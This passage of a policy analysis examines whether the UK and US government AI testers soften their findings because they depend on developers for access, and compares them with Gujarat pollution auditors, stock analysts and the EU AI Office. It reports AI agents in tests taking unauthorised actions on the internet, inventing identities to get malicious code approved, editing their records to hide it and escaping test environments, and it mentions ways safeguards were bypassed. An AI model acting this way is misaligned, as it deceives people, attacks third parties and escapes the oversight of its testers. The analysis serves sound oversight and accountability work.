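American policy and Anthropic's caution together best explain the record. Anthropic had learned from the June order that it could lose its best models overnight if Washington worried about foreign access. It could avoid a repeat by giving access to American organisations first and adding foreign ones as officials agreed. OpenAI had also restricted a model at the government's request, but had never received an export order. The senior official's claim that the policy covered every model is harder to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with that model first.

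Anthropic could still have punished AISI in a less visible way. If Washington was willing to make exceptions to the rule, Anthropic could have chosen not to request one for AISI, perhaps because it resented the August findings. Outsiders would see only that the rule applied to everyone. Messages between Anthropic and the cyber director's office could settle the question, but neither has published any.

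### Control by the supplier's government

Intelligence services usually deal with agencies of foreign governments, while AISI deals with private companies. The events of 2026 suggest that AISI's access depends on more than those companies' goodwill, since a company can be willing to share a model and still hold it back because its government objects. American officials seem to have had a large say in which foreigners could see Mythos 5.1, a model their government did not build. AISI's position is therefore closer to that of a service under the control principle than its agreements suggest.

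This reduces what AISI can gain by being tactful. Softening a report may protect access if the developer decides whether to send models, but if the US government decides for its own reasons, AISI may lose the model anyway. New Zealand lost American intelligence in 1985 over a policy its intelligence officers did not control. In the earlier illustrative model, a one-in-five chance each round of losing access for an unrelated reason reduced the value of access from 90 to about 26. A 20% risk of losing access by publishing then means an expected loss of about 5 instead of 18, so a tester that would have stayed silent about a fault worth 10 should now publish it.

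But fear of offending the company may simply be replaced by fear of offending its government. The Trump administration wants American AI companies to succeed, and British ministers may hesitate to let AISI publish something that would annoy the administration. Narayan's careful remarks in October are consistent with this. AISI's access had just come into doubt and, according to press accounts, been restored, and he neither confirmed the American request nor complained about it. Diplomats often behave this way when they have got what they wanted, so his restraint does not establish that ministers have softened any test result.

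AISI also chose its words carefully. On the day of Narayan's announcement, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which called for new controls on how companies develop advanced models but stated that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". This would reassure companies and an administration that dislikes foreign regulation. It is also accurate, since AISI has never been a regulator, and AISI might have written the same sentence even if its access had been fully secure.

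Unlike AISI, CAISI (now CAISSI) has reliable access to models, but it may lack the freedom to tell the public about them. It is part of the administration that restricted AISI's access, and the June settlement with Anthropic gave American officials more early access. Yet in November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect colleagues who still worked there, said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics feared that the administration would mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought a closer connection to the president might bring it more money and influence.

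AI developers, as well as Washington, control some of what testers and legislators need. METR had used Anthropic's internal data to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December, because the redacted material could help other developers move faster. It accepted that withholding it made METR's work harder to verify. Byrne replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not stop Anthropic from showing it to his committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

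Anthropic gave a commercial reason for this refusal and did not mention the US government. A British tester may therefore need permission from the US government to see a new model, and separate permission from the company to see the records that would help explain it. British legislation could put pressure on the company, but if it required a developer to share a model and an American order forbade that, the developer would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain.

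## What government testers have published about their suppliers

In May 2024 AISI published its first detailed test results, on the capabilities and safeguards of several leading models. It found that simple tricks could get round every model's safeguards, but it did not name the models, so the finding embarrassed the industry without harming any particular supplier. AISI soon began naming models. In November and December 2024, according to its list of publications, it and its American counterpart released joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

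A tester can name a model without criticising it. In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks and was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic had already limited access to the model because of what it could do, so the results supported the company's account and also served as advertising. Later that month AISI ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

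The same is true of the Zero Energy results in December 2026. Help Net Security reported that an official at the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, responded that it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. This should worry those companies, but it is not a criticism of OpenAI. Reports of weak safeguards, or of models doing harmful things nobody asked for, are better evidence of a tester's candour because no developer wants to advertise such faults.

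### Eight sets of findings

The table covers findings published between September 2025 and December 2026. CAISI made the first finding, but OpenAI announced it. The second is from AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which summarised two years of testing. Three of the models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, come from Chinese companies that publish their models' parameters.

| Date and tester | Models named | Adverse finding on safeguards or behaviour | Developer's review of the text | Limits stated | Judgement on release |
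|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, CAISI | ChatGPT Agent | Yes, attackers could take over a user's session | OpenAI wrote the account | Yes | No |
| December 2025, AISI | None in the government's summary | Yes, testers could get round every system's safeguards | Not mentioned | Not in the summary | No |
| April 2026, AISI | Claude Mythos Preview | No, capabilities only | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
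| July 2026, AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes, weak safeguards | Not mentioned | Yes | Only a general warning about open-weight models |
| July 2026, AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Yes, safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
| August 2026, AISI | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, unauthorised actions on the internet | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
| September 2026, AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, unauthorised attacks in a simulation | Not mentioned | Yes | No |
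| December 2026, AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra | No, capabilities only | Not mentioned | Yes | No |

The entries for December 2025, September 2026 and December 2026 rely on a government press release and on Help Net Security's summaries, which may have left out a disclosure.

AISI usually states the limits of its tests carefully, but it is much less open about the developer's part in a report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) wrote for an international network of government testers, recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. AISI partly does this. In August it described itself as a "trusted testing partner" that could switch off the developers' filters, but it did not mention whether Anthropic or OpenAI had read the text before publication or asked for changes.

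AISI also addresses most of its advice to people other than the developer. In April it told organisations to install security updates and control access to their networks. In August it drew lessons for itself and other evaluators, and again advised organisations to follow good security practice. It did not call on Anthropic to change anything in either report. In September it went a little further and suggested that sandboxing and monitoring might be needed alongside OpenAI's safeguards. A tester worried about its access might well write this way, but so might a tester that is not a regulator and advises the developer in private.

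Ministers and their press officers can soften a finding too. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced the Trends Report in December 2025. The press release said that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied across companies, but it did so in the first half of a sentence that ended "huge strides are being made". It then said that the time AISI needed to find a general way past a model's safeguards had risen from minutes to several hours. The order of these facts favours the companies, though all of them may be accurate, and the department had its own reasons to promote both AI and its work with developers.

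### Unauthorised actions in August

On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in its tests had targeted real people and organisations. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

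In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the attempts had only narrowly failed.

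Mythos 5 overstepped more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in nine of its 43 runs (21%) compared with one of 35 (3%). Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from that one run. The true difference may be smaller because the runs were not independent of each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

AISI named both models and gave the figures for each a week after discovering the problem. It could have protected Anthropic by reporting only that 8% of all runs had gone wrong, without naming any model. Its decision to publish the details is hard to reconcile with the idea that dependence on access prevents AISI from publishing any damaging findings.

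But AISI could not easily have kept this incident secret. It had to tell GitHub, which hosted the project, and it contacted other affected people. The maintainer had already seen the malicious code. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in the previous two weeks, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation revealed further cases on the same day as AISI. AISI's report therefore did the companies less harm than it would have done a month earlier. Under the earlier model of publication, even a tester that fears losing access may publish a finding that is likely to come out anyway.

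AISI also took some of the blame. It had set up some of the tasks wrongly, which led the agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. It had not told them to keep off the open internet, and it had no system for monitoring the runs as they happened. The programmer Simon Willison considered the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising" when AISI had given them internet access and turned off the filters, so AISI's admissions look more like honest reporting than excuses for its suppliers. AISI added that its mistakes did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to complete the task properly.

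The companies did not dismiss the findings. OpenAI published its own account of the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and noted that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Anthropic said it planned to assess the records of Mythos 5's runs itself.

On 23 October AISI published a follow-up analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. If AISI saw this as punishment and feared more, it had good reason to drop the subject. The follow-up is less impressive if AISI was already sure that American policy was the reason it couldn't test the model, since silence would then have gained it little.

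### GPT-6 Astra in September

AISI's next major criticism was of OpenAI. The company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to the AI news site Transformer. "Aligned" means that a model acts as its developer and users intend. Before the release, AISI had tested in a simulation whether the model would attack targets without permission.

Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Such an attack hides malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. It still occasionally carried out attacks after AISI rewrote its instructions to make the limits explicit.

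OpenAI's own results suggested the opposite trend. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's safety overview said that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than its predecessor to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Both sets of results may be correct, because AISI designed its simulation to resemble the incidents of that summer. But AISI's finding that the new model behaved worse than the old one in at least one important setting undermined a claim OpenAI was using to sell the new model.

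This is better evidence of candour than the August report, since nobody outside the test had seen the simulated attacks. But AISI was adding detail to a criticism that OpenAI had already allowed to become public. OpenAI's system card, a document on the model's capabilities and risks, described external tests in which GPT-6 Astra attacked the supply chain and created fake identities. Transformer discussed AISI's finding shortly after the launch, and AISI published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released the model.

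The delay let OpenAI present the finding first, in the way it chose. Socket, a software security company, noted that the launch announcement omitted the unfavourable outside results, so anyone who read only the announcement would have seen the comparison that favoured GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had published on launch day, customers would have had both accounts at once. It may have needed the extra weeks to finish its analysis, or it may have agreed to wait.

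### Models that need no permission

If fear of losing access softens reports, testers should be harsher about open-weight models than about closed ones of similar quality.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek seems to fit this prediction. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof of American superiority and a warning against relying on foreign AI.

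However, CAISI's instructions to look for faults in adversaries' systems could also explain its harsh report. The open-weight models it has criticised are Chinese, while the models it gets through voluntary agreements are American. Its reports on American open-weight models, such as those OpenAI has released, could help separate the two explanations. If CAISI were gentle with those models too, the developer's nationality would explain the difference in its reports better than whether CAISI relies on the developer for access.

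Differences in purpose add to the problem. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with American models. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 on average, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. The report also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. It gave no equivalent result for the American models because the testers had turned off those models' safeguards. They had a sound technical reason for doing so, but as a result the report criticised only the Chinese model's safeguards.

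Kimi K3 is also an imperfect example of a model that anyone can test. Moonshot released it on 16 July but had not yet published its parameters when the report appeared a week later. The testers ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

AISI's work is a better guide than CAISI's because AISI does not take instructions from the US government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The two models' safeguards did little to obstruct the tests. But AISI was not hostile to the models. It described the benefits of open-weight models before their risks, noted that its tests probably underestimated what these two could do, and reported that they were much cheaper to run than comparable closed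 models.

AISI's own July report stressed that the gap was narrowing, while its joint report with CAISI that month stressed that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the best American models. Both descriptions were reasonable. AISI was asking how long defenders had before open-weight models caught up with older closed models, whereas the joint report compared Kimi K3 with the newest closed ones. A tester can therefore make a model look strong or weak by choosing what to compare it with, and may do so for reasons unrelated to access.

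AISI made one criticism of open-weight models that it did not make of its suppliers' products. It warned that releasing one with dangerous capabilities "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Nothing else in the eight sets of findings comes as close to a judgement on release. AISI had a good reason to treat these models differently, because a company can withdraw a closed model or improve its safeguards but cannot recall parameters once they are published.

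AISI's most damaging findings concern models it could test only with the developer's permission. A strong reluctance to criticise those developers would have produced the opposite pattern. A weaker reluctance is still possible, because the closed models were more capable and AISI tested their behaviour as well as their skill, which could also explain the more damaging findings. A fairer test would put GLM-5.2 through the same simulation as GPT-6 Astra and compare how AISI described the results.

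### When the government silences its own tester

CAISI's silence may have little to do with its suppliers. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the president's new executive order on AI into effect (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whose office reportedly made the later request to keep new models from AISI.

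Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which would be a reason to keep some results secret. Administration officials also disagreed about the order, which some thought gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. Neither the White House nor CAISI responded to Gizmodo's questions.

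The week before, OpenAI had called for the administration to strengthen CAISI. OpenAI might have had its own motives, but its position makes it less likely that CAISI stopped publishing for fear of losing access to that company's models. A general pause would hold back even favourable reports, which a tester afraid of its supplier would still want to publish.

CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment with AISI about six weeks later, so the pause was either short or incomplete. If officials made an exception for a Chinese model and not for American ones, American companies would have gained a form of protection without asking for it. The known facts do not establish whether this happened, but they do show that a tester's silence can benefit its suppliers even if its staff are willing to criticise them.

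The administration was equally secretive about the rules for testing. The executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to draw up a framework covering which models the government would review before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House discussed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. Only companies that might take part in the voluntary process would know the details.

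Chris McGuire, the former White House official, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House may have wanted to protect national security or to avoid outsiders' comments. Because of the secrecy, people who use AI products know less about the testing than the companies involved. If a company releases a model and the government publishes nothing about it, the public cannot tell whether officials found a fault, found nothing, or never tested the model because it fell outside the rules.

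### Findings that outsiders cannot count

A tester that makes 30 damaging findings and publishes six would have the same public record as one that makes six and publishes them all. AISI's August and September reports show that it will publish sharp criticism of named suppliers, but not what share of its criticism it publishes. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations also doesn't show how many found something wrong.

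In July 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given AISI their recent main models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI's list of publications to late October includes several reports devoted to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none devoted to a Google model, though it includes a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. AISI may have had nothing striking to report, since it often publishes when a model sets a record on its cyber tests. Google may have published AISI's results itself or negotiated stricter terms. AISI may also have feared offending Google, but there is no particular evidence for that.

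A chilling effect should most suppress moderately severe findings, such as a ranking of companies by the strength of their safeguards. This ranking would be useful to customers and unwelcome to the company ranked last. AISI evidently has some of the information, since the government's summary of the Trends Report mentioned that protection varied across companies, but the summary did not name the weakest. Naming it might have helped criminals choose a target. AISI could reduce this danger by publishing the ranking after the company had improved its safeguards. If AISI still refused to name the company then, the refusal would be more suspicious.

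AISI and CAISI could also publish a list of every model they test, with the dates and a broad reason whenever they withhold a report. ISED recommends that evaluators tailor their disclosures to each audience, giving the public less detail than governments or the developer. The list would let outsiders count the missing reports without revealing how to attack a model.

MPs can also learn about unpublished findings by questioning officials about work that the officials cannot describe in a public report, but only if the officials attend. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director on 7 September that the committee he chairs had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work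 together with Parliament" and asked for a reply by 15 September.

The delay is a failure of accountability, but there is no sign that AISI was protecting a supplier. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and AISI spent part of the summer dealing with the Mythos 5 incident. Still, without a meeting, MPs cannot ask AISI what it has left out of its reports, or who wanted it left out.

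## Studies of inspectors made less dependent on those they inspect

Outsiders cannot count the criticisms that AISI or CAISI may have withheld, because they do not know what the testers found. Researchers in other fields have measured the truth themselves and compared it with what inspectors reported. The best example is an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Studies of stock market analysts are less conclusive, but analysts are more like AI testers, because they depend on companies more for information than for fees. The European Union now has legal powers over AI developers that AISI lacks, so it is possible to see how a public body uses them.

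### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories likely to cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The High Court of Gujarat created the system with several safeguards. No firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. A factory that submits no audit risks closure.

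Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit, randomly assigned 233 to the new system for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
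|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

The old fee was too low to pay for an honest audit of most factories. Most of the factories studied were textile factories, where visiting three times a year and analysing the samples cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had apparently been filing reports without taking all the readings.

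Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. For particles in the air, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 41% were. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

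The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Average factory pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a factory from the middle to about the 42nd percentile.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. These firms reported higher pollution at the factories the researchers had assigned to them than at the others they audited, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

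### What Gujarat can teach AI testers

Duflo and colleagues changed assignment, payment and checking together, so they could not measure the effect of each separately. They believe the changes reinforced each other. With a higher fee alone, a factory could still have bribed its auditor, and with rechecks alone, auditors known for leniency would still have got more work. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but it comes from outside the randomised comparison.

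AISI's staff lack the strongest incentive to lie that auditors in Gujarat had before the reform. They receive the same salary whatever they report, and no developer can replace them with a cheaper rival that promises a clean result. A similar reform of AISI would therefore probably have a much smaller effect.

The experiment also did not test fear of losing access. Factories had a legal duty to submit an audit under both systems, although about three in ten submitted none in a typical year. But the old system shows that a legal duty to accept inspection does not guarantee honest reports. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, Illinois will have the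 arrangement that failed in Gujarat. In September 2026, California created an official status for evaluators that can show they are independent, but it does not require developers to use them.

Rechecks would be easier to copy. In Gujarat, if an auditor falsified 10 readings, there was an 89% chance that engineers would repeat at least one of them. A second tester could repeat a random fifth of AISI's tests after a model's release. However, a recheck is better at catching a false figure than a missing criticism. Gujarat's auditors could not leave out a pollutant because they had to report on a fixed list, whereas AISI decides what to test and what to publish. To catch omissions, AISI would need to list its planned tests in advance and let the second tester compare that list with the published report.

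Franker reports might also affect AI developers less than they affected the factories, because AISI can embarrass a developer but cannot penalise it. Gujarat's regulator could punish factories, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. It reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and pollution fell most at the dirtiest factories.

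### Financial analysts and company managers

Analysts at banks and brokerage firms forecast companies' profits and advise investors whether to buy or sell shares. The companies they cover do not normally pay them for this. But managers know more about their business than outsiders do, and a manager who resents a "sell" recommendation can stop returning the analyst's calls.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for signs that managers treated analysts this way. They had no record of private conversations, so they compared the accuracy of each analyst's profit forecasts with that of other analysts' forecasts, before and after a recommendation. If managers told an analyst more after a favourable recommendation, that analyst's forecasts should improve. The data covered about 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the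 University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). Analysts who made more favourable recommendations did improve more than those who made less favourable ones.

Managers' help is a plausible explanation, though analysts might also work harder on companies they have just recommended. Even if Chen and Matsumoto are right, their result suggests only that companies reward praise with information, not that analysts changed their recommendations to earn it. In the earlier model of a tester's decision to publish, this would be a reason to think the risk of retaliation is real, but it would not show how testers respond to that risk.

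The US government tried to end private briefings in 2000. Under Regulation Fair Disclosure, a company that gives important unpublished information to selected analysts or investors must also give it to the public. The rule took effect that October. Only about a fifth of the period Chen and Matsumoto studied came after it, so their overall result mostly describes the old system.

Access to managers remained valuable under the new rule. Green, Jame and colleagues, in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2014), studied conferences where brokerage firms bring managers and investors together. Share prices reacted more to recommendation changes from analysts whose firms had hosted the company. Firms that hosted conferences also produced more accurate and timely profit forecasts than firms that did not.

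The effect on share prices was strongest in the days after a conference, which suggests that the meetings themselves helped analysts. That timing would be harder to explain if analysts looked better informed only because their brokerage firm had invited companies they already understood well. The result means that managers still had something valuable to withhold from unfriendly analysts, but it does not establish that they still favoured friendly ones.

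Managers can also control a discussion that everyone can hear. On an earnings call, they answer analysts' questions about the company's latest results and choose who gets to ask. *Playing Favorites*, a study of these calls, found that companies that disproportionately called on analysts with favourable opinions tended to perform worse afterwards. One explanation is that managers with bad news to hide were avoiding the people most likely to ask about it.

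### A rule against favouritism

Regulation Fair Disclosure stops a company from telling some people and not others, but it does not entitle analysts to any information. A similar rule for AI would let a developer refuse all outside testers, but not deny a critical tester the access it gives to rival testers. That would protect testers from selective punishment without requiring the government to decide which models companies must share.

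The analyst studies suggest that companies would respond to such a rule by looking for forms of help it did not cover, such as the time their engineers spend answering questions. An American rule might also protect only American testers, in which case it would not have prevented Anthropic from giving Mythos 5.1 to organisations in the United States but not to AISI.

Analysts resemble AISI's staff more closely than Gujarat's auditors do, because their employers pay them and the companies they study control useful information. But an analyst who loses access may lose clients to a better-informed competitor. AISI has no paying clients, so its officials can publish an unwelcome report without any immediate effect on their income.

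The institute as a whole may still have a lot to lose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI's work currently centres on access to models before release, and that it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. Officials who want AISI to stay relevant may therefore worry about losing access even though their salaries are safe. They may also be thinking of their own careers, since AISI pays less than the private sector and some may later want a job with a developer. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the analyst studies measured the effect of such job prospects.

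### The European Union's first use of its powers

The European Union has tried to solve the access problem with a law. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for inadequate safety measures is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

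The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Its officials also work for a public body, and developers do not pay them for their findings. If a lack of legal power makes AISI timid, one would expect the AI Office to be more candid.

The Commission began by writing to leading developers in late August to ask about their safety and security practices, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked about independent evaluation and how companies monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent separate letters to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, asking them to provide the summaries and explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules.

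Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission can make a more formal request by issuing a decision. Mätzler called the AI Office's approach before August very cooperative. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

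On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. But the Commission did not know how many incidents had occurred or which had happened in Europe, and had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The legal duty to report is therefore of little help to the Commission when a company has not noticed an incident.

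### More requests, but not yet franker findings

If the information a company supplies is inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It had not announced an evaluation when Virkkunen spoke in November, and her officials were still analysing the replies to the August letters. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had not found any breach of the law or imposed a penalty. Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and formal investigations could follow.

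AISI has no legal power, but it has so far published much more than the Commission about the faults of named models. The Commission has produced nothing comparable to AISI's August and September reports on unauthorised attacks. However, the Commission had held its powers for only about three months by early November, and it may want to keep evidence private in case it later brings a legal case, so the difference does not show that legal power makes officials less candid.

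Virkkunen said there was a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough, and that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was just as direct in October, telling developers that if they could not adequately control the risks, "do not release the system", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Narayan's institute depends on voluntary access and Virkkunen's officials do not, so tough general statements do not seem to require legal power. Neither was criticising a particular model, though, and doing so might be harder for a minister who needs its developer's cooperation.

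The clearest advantage of legal power so far is that the Commission can keep asking questions. It sent its second set about ten weeks after the first, and the companies cannot stop cooperating without risking a penalty or leaving the European market. A tester that relies on goodwill might hesitate to ask for more so soon.

The law's reach before a model's release is less clear. According to Hardwareluxx, the AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Specialists doubted that the Act covered the summer's escapes, but a Commission official argued that it could if an escape affected the European market. AISI does some of its most useful work before release, when a developer can still fix a fault without recalling a product. If European law gave officials firm rights only after release, it would be a poor substitute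 for AISI's voluntary agreements.

### The British case for voluntary cooperation

In an earlier reply to MPs, the British government agreed that AI needed specific legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. It also planned to put AISI on a "statutory footing", according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

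That phrase can mean two things. Parliament could pass a law that establishes AISI and makes it harder for ministers to close it or interfere with its work, or one that gives AISI a legal right to models. The government's stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers, which suggests that it meant the first kind of law. Such a law would help protect AISI from ministers, but a developer could still refuse to provide a model.

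The main argument for voluntary cooperation is that companies share more, and sooner, with a tester they trust. OpenAI and Anthropic have told AISI about known weaknesses in their safeguards, which a law might not have required them to disclose. A company that expects a fine may answer only the exact question and have lawyers check every reply. EU officials were still studying the first replies in November, while AISI published an account of its July tests within about a week of discovering the agents' unauthorised actions. The comparison is imperfect because AISI was reporting on its own tests and the Commission was checking whether companies had obeyed the law.

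Ministers can also point out that AISI has usually received the models it wanted. Narayan used this argument to defend the voluntary system in July 2026, though he told Parliament that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach, eWeek reported. The argument weakened in September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. Even when a company gives generous access, the tester may be reluctant to criticise it because there is more access to lose.

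### The case for a legal right

Critics want to stop companies from being able to refuse testers access to their models. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called in *Safety first?* for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a legal right to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but according to the Society for Computers & Law, companies set different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them.

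The critics disagree about who should have the power. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become the regulator. This would put the technical experts in charge of enforcement, but developers might then fear that any question from AISI could lead to a penalty. The committee prefers a separate regulator, but developers might still be guarded if they expected AISI to pass on whatever it learned.

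An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed one way to reduce that fear. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators would not be allowed to penalise companies on the basis of certain information they must report, but could still investigate independently. A British law could similarly protect what developers tell AISI, so they would risk less by being open. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could disclose a serious fault to AISI mainly to avoid punishment for it.

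A legal right of access to models would remove only some of the reasons for caution. It would stop a developer that sells its model in Britain from punishing AISI by withholding it. It might not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. It also would not protect AISI's staff from ministers who wanted a report softened for diplomatic reasons. For civil servants, a legally protected right to publish may matter as much as a right of access.

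Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a third option: making AISI less dependent on early access. They propose that it help British firms become trusted evaluators, and that it study problems that need outside researchers more than unreleased models, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. AISI already provides free evaluation software called Inspect, which other national institutes use. This work would give AISI other reasons to exist, so losing access to a model would matter less. But ministers would have to widen AISI's role, and they could not learn from this work what an unreleased model can do.

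### Where British legislation stands

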